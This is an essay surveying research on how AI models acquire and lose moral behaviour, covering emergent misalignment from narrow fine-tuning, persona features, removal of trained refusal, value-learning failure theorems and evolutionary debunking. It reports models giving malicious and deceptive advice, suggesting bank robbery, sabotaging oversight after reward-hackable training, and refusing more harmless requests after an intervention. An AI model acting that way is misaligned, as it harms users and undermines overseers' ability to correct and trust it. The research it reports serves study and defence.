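In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a small amount of bad training can change a model's behavior in many areas at once. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

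*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the two main controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a class did not have it either, so the flaws themselves are not the cause. The effect depends on what the flaws imply about whoever supplies them. Supplying them on request helps a teacher, while supplying them to an unsuspecting user puts that user at risk.

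OpenAI researchers repeated and extended the work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned models on wrong advice about one subject at a time, then tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

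| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct code or correct advice | No broad misalignment |
| Wrong advice on any one of eight subjects, including law, health and mathematics | Broad misalignment, more than from insecure code |
| The same wrong advice, given to a model that had never had safety training | About as much misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
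| Reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that the model could cheat at | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |
| 200 harmless examples after training on insecure code | The misalignment disappeared |

The reinforcement learning result is surprising because a reward is only a number and contains no example of a harmful character to copy. Wang and colleagues infer that training draws on something already present in the model. To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

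This suggests that the model had learned how villains talk from its pretraining text, and that a few thousand bad answers pushed it towards playing one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. A search of a million web documents for the features' likely sources returned stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

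*Follow the Gradient* reports a related explanation, that behaving badly in general is an easier and more stable solution for a network to learn than behaving badly on only one subject. A network that learned to give bad advice only about cars would also have to learn to tell questions about cars from other questions.

### A shared disposition, or similar prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the training prompts. For 12 combinations of model and training data, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the model's activation space before any fine-tuning. The average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73. If a model stored its moral rules separately, bad training about code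 should affect only code, whereas if it had a single moral faculty, the same training should damage all its conduct about equally. The results fall between these two predictions.

The format of the training data also had a large effect on misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, one format produced about half as many misaligned answers as the other on average. This is hard to explain if the model simply learns that it is wicked, because bad medical advice is just as bad when written as code.

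They also found no single direction for misalignment in general. Models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had similar misalignment directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3%.

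Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. On average, the instructed models showed almost no correlation between distance and harm, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not just switch on an evil persona. But the results varied a lot between models. In one of the four, harm declined with distance as much under the instruction as it did after fine-tuning.

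Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did find shared parameters. They identified a small set involved in emergent misalignment and set them to zero before fine-tuning. The models could still learn the narrow bad behaviour, but it spread less. Zeroing parameters found with one kind of bad advice often limited the spread from another kind too. However, the three kinds were medical, financial and sporting advice, which all have the format that Li found to produce similar directions. The parameters may therefore be specific to bad advice rather than common to bad conduct in general.

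Other work suggests caution about how stable this moral structure is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things directly. It describes the reason misalignment spreads so broadly as still contested.

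The most defensible reading is that a model's good conduct is a distributed disposition whose parts are linked. Training that damages one part affects others, most strongly those that the model represents as similar. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the foundations are separate directions with a common component, although nobody has shown that this component plays any role in emergent misalignment. The links do not follow moral categories closely, since it matters whether bad advice takes the form of conversation or code. People probably differ in this respect, since a programmer who picks up careless habits at work does not usually start recommending crimes.

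### What a child hears

Language models show that moral distinctions can be learned from some body of evidence, but this does not settle whether children could learn them from the evidence they get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, while recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens. By that estimate, a child has heard at most about 35 million words by the age of five. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens receives hundreds of thousands of times as much. Even the structure that appeared early in the training of Reblitz-Richardson's model took a lot of text compared with what a child hears, because each training step covers a large batch of documents.

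Researchers have responded to the same objection about grammar by training models on only 10 or 100 million tokens, and these models learn some kinds of grammatical knowledge. The encyclopedia calls the results preliminary but encouraging to both sides. A similar test for morality would need text like the speech small children hear, since a hundred million words of newspapers and novels contain far more moral argument than that speech does.

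In other ways, children have better evidence. They see the tears and the broken toy as well as hearing the words, and when they hit someone, that person reacts directly to them. A language model in pretraining only reads about such things. This makes its success more impressive, although extra information helps a learner only if it can tell which parts are relevant.

A larger problem is that people wrote the text the models learn from. If humans do have an innate moral grammar, its effects appear throughout the web, in verdicts, apologies, laws and arguments about trolley problems. A model trained on this text would reproduce the structure without needing it built in. Similarly, someone could work out the rules of chess from records of games, but the records exist only because the players already knew the rules. Nativists can therefore accept every result about language models and still hold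 that the first humans to make moral judgments needed something innate.

Researchers could partly get around this by removing the relevant evidence from the training data. Linguists have trained models on text without the sentences thought essential for learning a construction, and in some cases the models learned it anyway. For morality, researchers could remove every passage that discusses harm as a means or as a side effect, then test whether the model still distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case. If it did, ordinary language about plans and accidents would be enough to teach the distinction. But the filter would also have to catch indirect evidence, such as novels in which readers are meant to forgive one killer and not another.

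A network's design may also contain hidden biases, according to the encyclopedia. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, are good at linking words that are far apart, which may give them a head start in grammar. A hidden bias towards fairness or loyalty is much less plausible, and the probes found no sign of one before training. For morality, the stronger objections are about how much text the models are trained on and who wrote it.

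### Knowing what people condemn

To predict human text, a language model has to represent what people approve of, but it doesn't need to have the same preferences. A base model has to continue a sermon and a swindler's letter equally well, so it must represent honesty and dishonesty without any general preference for honesty.

Emergent misalignment shows that a model can keep its moral knowledge without acting on it. After training on insecure code, a model's advice became consistently bad, which takes some knowledge of what people consider bad. If the training had destroyed that knowledge, the advice would probably have become haphazard. Some of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained even mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought. Psychopathic offenders are a loose human parallel, since they too can often identify what other people condemn.

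Orgad and colleagues produced the opposite separation. They disabled a small set of parameters that post-trained models rely on when they comply with harmful requests. The models largely lost the ability to write harmful answers but could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. The models kept most of their general abilities, though they refused more harmless requests than before. The researchers compare the method to studies of patients with brain damage. The result resembles the selective losses that neurologists have looked for, but not found, in moral judgment.

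However, the specialised part produces harmful text rather than judging it. It is also largely a product of training. In base models, the researchers could not remove harmful answers without damaging other abilities much more. In one model whose training they followed stage by stage, the clearest separation appeared only when its developers trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. Like the brain area for written words, this mechanism shows that a general learner can develop a specialised part without having it built in.

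These results count against Railton's hope that learned ethics would be hard to remove without damaging intelligence. Training on a few thousand examples turned helpful models malicious, but the models could still write coherent and well-informed answers. Railton had in mind a machine that developed concern for others as it came to understand them, whereas developers train a language model to behave well after it has acquired most of its knowledge.

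Language models therefore already have much of what innate moral concepts would supply for value learning. Shown the cake-eater, a language model will describe the person as liking cake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the model adopts the assumptions that human writers make about each other, including any that are wrong. But the model does not have to discover those assumptions from behaviour, and an engineer does not have to write them down. Pretraining does not give the model a motive to help the person get the cake, so that motive has to come from post-training or from some built-in drive.

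## How value learning can fail under each view

A machine's moral starting point can come from a list of principles, a built-in drive or the text it trains on, and any of these can be wrong. The harm depends on how much weight the machine gives the mistaken assumption and whether later evidence can correct it.

### When a built-in assumption is false

Suppose a machine starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the people it observes give no weight to the welfare of outsiders, when in fact they do. If people are twice as likely to help a stranger when they give weight to outsiders' welfare, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favor of the machine's false belief halve each time it sees someone help a stranger.

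| Helpful acts observed | Odds that outsiders do not count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 3 | 12.4 to 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 7 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 14 | 1 to 165 |

The machine first favours the truth at the seventh observation. If the evidence were weaker, with each act favouring the truth by only 1.1 to 1, the machine would need 49 observations.

If the machine starts by giving the true explanation a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The machine has to explain every helpful act some other way, perhaps by assuming that the helpers expect a favour in return, and it can become very confident in that explanation.

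Even a correctable prior can do harm, because the machine may have to act before it has seen seven helpful acts. The prior may also slow its learning, since a machine that thinks outsiders don't matter has little reason to pay attention to how people treat them.

An engineer can avoid the worst case by leaving some probability on every hypothesis that might be true. But a machine also excludes any hypothesis it cannot represent, as Kleiman-Weiner's learner does with a principle of spite. This mistake is harder to notice because nobody has to decide to rule the hypothesis out.

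### Theorems about mistaken models of people

The example assumes that the machine knows how likely each act is under each hypothesis. To know that, it needs a model of how people turn their values into choices, which will also contain errors.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about such errors. The discouraging result covers choices from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any set of observed choices, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose reward function the machine infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is contrived, because they depart from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

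The encouraging result excludes people like this by assuming log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. In that case,

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model, and c is a positive number that is larger when the assumption holds more strongly. Halving the gap then halves the limit on the error.

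Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft. Players often crashed too early because they did not allow for gravity, so a machine that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank as the researchers made the machine's model of the players more realistic, and they saw no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a huge mistake.

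Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measured error differently. They compared reward functions by how each ranks possible courses of action, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the opposite ranking). If a machine is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

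Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour cannot reveal bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Suppose a machine assumes that a person multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.9. A bonus of 1,000 today and a penalty of 1,111 tomorrow then cancel, so the machine could include both in the reward function it infers. If the person really multiplies by 0.91, the penalty is worth 1,011 today, and the pair adds a loss of 11 that the person does not feel. This false loss could be arbitrarily large, because nothing in the person's behaviour limits the size of the bonus.

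Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small mistakes about the effects of actions. But a machine can safely misjudge β, the strength of a person's tendency to pick the better option, as long as it correctly assumes that β is positive.

These worst-case results show that a machine's designers cannot guarantee a small error in general, but not that the error will usually be large. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that an inductive bias alone does little to make such a guarantee possible. For example, a machine biased towards seeing people as sensible will be right about a cake lover but wrong about someone who really picks the worse option.

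The guarantee can improve if the machine considers only a limited set of reward functions that always includes the true one. If the set only probably includes the true one, the guarantee holds only with that probability. Built-in moral structure can therefore make a machine more reliable, but only to the extent that the structure accurately describes the people the machine observes.

Some mistakes about people are also worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines machines that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shop has run out of almonds and someone buys peanuts, a machine that assumes almonds were in stock may infer that the person dislikes them. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the machine assumes they had, judged by their real values, so the machine's estimate shifts strongly towards the opposite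 values.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly treating people as roughly rational harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away. A machine that assumes they noticed both will infer that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

### Mistaking means for ends

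If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. If she dislikes it, an assistant that assumes she likes it will cook more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to the worst possible outcome.

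Their proof uses an abstract example with three situations. For a concrete version, suppose a woman takes the train to visit her family after about 100 ordinary days at home. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, the day on the train −1, and the day with her family 1,000. Over the 102-day cycle, she averages about 9.8 a day.

A machine observes a woman repeatedly choosing to board the train and wrongly assigns a reward of 50 to a day on it, when the true reward is −1. This error is small compared with the value of a visit. But the machine now calculates that her usual routine is worth about 10.3 a day and that staying on the train forever is worth 50 a day. It therefore keeps her on the train, which gives her the lowest average reward she could have.

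Marklund and colleagues also proved that a common way of learning rewards makes this mistake. People compare short pieces of behaviour, and the method treats their choices as based only on what happens within each piece. If people also think about where each piece is leading, the machine counts progress towards a goal as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues proved only for the three-situation example that this leads to the worst outcome, but they expect similar failures wherever the best things are rare and a step towards them can be repeated indefinitely.

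The danger that value learning fails is greatest if people learn their values. On Sotala's account, the good feeling that comes with keeping a promise is partly a stored estimate of the rewards that usually follow. A machine that treated this feeling as an end might persuade people to make pointless promises so that they could keep them. But treating only innate rewards as ends would also fail, because people come to care about keeping promises even when no reward follows. If a dislike of betrayal were part of people's innate rewards, the machine would have one less value to classify as a means or an end.

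### Should a machine aim at evolved morality?

A machine could learn human values perfectly and still have the wrong target. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for a target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Nobody knows whether extrapolating human values this way would produce a single answer.

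Roger Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, suggests a more scientific definition, in which human values are the adaptations that evolution gave humans about which outcomes to prefer. They include a liking for flowers and mild weather, and the compromises that let people live together. For example, most people would like all the money in the bank but accept that most of it is not theirs. Dearnaley applies the intuition of fairness to whose interests count, and concludes that everyone's do, more or less equally.

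Dearnaley would use the definition to tell an almost-aligned machine what to investigate, rather than write these values into the machine by hand. Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology is immature and that much of it is plausible stories that are hard to test.

Evolved intuitions do not rank every outcome. Dearnaley describes them as an approximate partial ordering, meaning that they place some outcomes above others but leave many pairs unranked. A machine's utility function, which gives every outcome a score, is acceptable if it agrees with all the rankings that the intuitions do provide:

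if A ranks above B, then U(A) > U(B)

Suppose the outcomes are a thriving society that stresses individual freedom, a thriving society that stresses group cohesion, and human extinction. Shared intuitions put both societies above extinction but do not rank the societies against each other. Without ties, there are six ways to order the three outcomes, and only the two that put extinction last are acceptable. The definition would rule out a machine that ranked extinction above either society, but someone would still have to choose between freedom and cohesion.

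How much the partial ordering contains depends on how the dispute over innateness is resolved. If people have an innate moral grammar, it could include detailed judgments about harm and intention. If Turner is right that genes cannot attach rewards to learned concepts directly, the evolved part may consist mostly of simple drives and ways of learning. Human biology would then contain fewer moral judgments, and machines would have to learn the rest from what cultures teach.

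One reader objected that evolved values include tribalism, ambition and a desire for dominance, so a machine that copied them could be dangerous. The reader added that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The machine that starts at 99 to 1 against outsiders might therefore be accurately copying one evolved tendency.

Dearnaley replied that small-group loyalty no longer suits a connected world with nuclear weapons, and that people should treat the whole species as their tribe. The reader pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are still destroying one another. Dearnaley's advice may be good, but it depends on judging an evolved tendency by its consequences and correcting it. Evolutionary psychology can help explain why people want such corrections, but a machine cannot learn from it which ones to make.

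Dearnaley deals with this partly by bringing back a limited form of CEV. Where an evolved preference has become harmful, as the taste for sugar and fat has, the machine should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more. When another reader said that the proposal continued CEV rather than replacing it, Dearnaley largely agreed. The proposal gives value learning a clearer place to start, but the hardest decisions still depend on how people would revise their values.

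### Evolutionary debunking

The evolutionary origin of a value may also be a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

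An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced some of our values.
2. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not it is morally correct.
3. Therefore, we are not justified in holding those values, unless we have some other reason to.

Some philosophers use the argument against particular values, such as a desire for retribution or a preference for our own species, while others use it against all moral beliefs. The argument is very controversial, and critics object that similar reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. Someone who thinks human attitudes create moral facts can also resist it, because values then do not have to match an independent truth. Dale and Saad do not try to settle the dispute, but they argue that it matters for alignment even if the arguments fail.

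If an argument against all values succeeded, developers would have no values they could justifiably give a machine. A successful argument against particular values would change less of what the machine should learn. For example, if people dismissed the interests of digital minds only because their ancestors needed to cooperate with other humans, developers might have to count those interests.

Aiming at human preferences does not avoid the issue, because many people want to revise their values when they learn something important about them. The same applies to Dearnaley's proposal, which makes no claim about moral truth. A debunking argument therefore does not show that its definition of human values is false, but people who accept the argument could decide that some of the values the definition describes are not worth preserving.

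A machine might also meet these arguments after training and change its own values. Dale and Saad find problems with each obvious way to prevent this:

| What developers might try | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Remove the arguments from the training data | The premises are scattered through many texts, and a capable machine could work the arguments out again |
| Train the machine to ignore them | A capable machine may respond to them anyway |
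| Train it to accept all of them | It could soon abandon values that people want it to keep |
| Train it to accept only good ones | It could apply the lesson too widely |

As an example of the last problem, a machine might learn to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice comes from tribal instincts. It might then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Hiding the arguments could also backfire if the machine discovered the omission and inferred that its developers had something to hide.

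These dangers are conjectures, since Dale and Saad report no experiments. They suggest a machine should err towards changing its values too little, because one bad change could make a safe and powerful machine dangerous. This caution is sensible when the machine's values are good, but it would also protect the false assumption about outsiders. They therefore want people to be able to correct the machine.

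Values learned from culture face similar doubts, so showing that morality is learned would not make it immune to debunking. If a politician makes someone favour a tax just by mentioning it alongside loyalty, the origin of that opinion gives no reason to think the tax is good. A machine could apply the same reasoning to its own training, since its developers chose its values and may have had poor reasons.

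### Separable and distributed failures

How a machine stores its values affects how they could fail. If it stored its moral values in a separable part, that part would be its version of a moral module.

| Design | Possible consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separable moral part | Developers can inspect and test it on its own | Conjectured |
| Separable moral part | It can fail, or someone can remove it, while other abilities survive | Shown for trained refusal; conjectured for moral judgment |
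| Distributed disposition | No single fault disables all of it | Conjectured |
| Distributed disposition | Developers cannot certify it piece by piece | Conjectured |
| Distributed disposition | A change in one area spreads to many others | Shown for some training; conjectured for arguments |

A separable moral part would be easier to test because developers could give it thousands of case descriptions and check its verdicts. But passing the test would not show that the whole machine was safe. Suppose the part correctly forbids surgery on patients who have refused it. If the rest of the machine mistakes a refusal for consent, the moral part will receive a false description and approve the operation. Developers would also have to check that the machine used the part and followed its verdicts.

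A separate moral module would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted a machine without morals. Researchers have removed much of the trained refusal of harmful requests from language models while leaving most of their other abilities intact. Refusal is only one part of moral conduct, so this does not show that moral judgment as a whole could be removed as easily.

If moral conduct depends on many general abilities, a fault in one of them might leave the rest working. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex still condemn unjustified harm, which is some evidence for this in humans. The idea looks doubtful for language models, because strengthening a single internal feature has made most of one model's answers harmful. Someone can redirect a disposition by changing one part of it, even if it involves many parts.

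Certifying the machine is difficult because its abilities interact. Suppose it has ten abilities, each with two possible settings. If the abilities never affected one another, developers could check every setting with 20 tests, but if any combination could produce a new fault, they would need 1,024. A real network has far more than ten parts, and nobody has a complete list of them. Developers can still test the machine's overall conduct, but not in every situation it will meet.

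A distributed disposition may also shift as a whole. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can cause bad conduct in many other areas, though unevenly. Dale and Saad's worry about friends and family is that an argument could have a similar effect if a machine applied one principle to many values at once. A separable part might not prevent this, because a machine that could revise the part's rules might apply the same principle to all of them.

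Dale and Saad's own solution is an AI parliament, in which several machines with different moral outlooks vote on what to do. The parliament acts only if most or all of them agree. They suggest testing a small version with three copies of GPT-4, trained to hold different views. The researchers would present a debunking argument against the belief that early death is bad, then ask the members to vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would block the killing.

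This protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly approving, all three would do so only once in 1,000 votes if their errors were independent, but once in ten, as often as a single member, if they always made the same mistakes. Three copies of one model share their pretraining, so their errors would probably be far from independent. The parliament also relies on inaction being safe, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that it isn't safe for a machine driving on a motorway.
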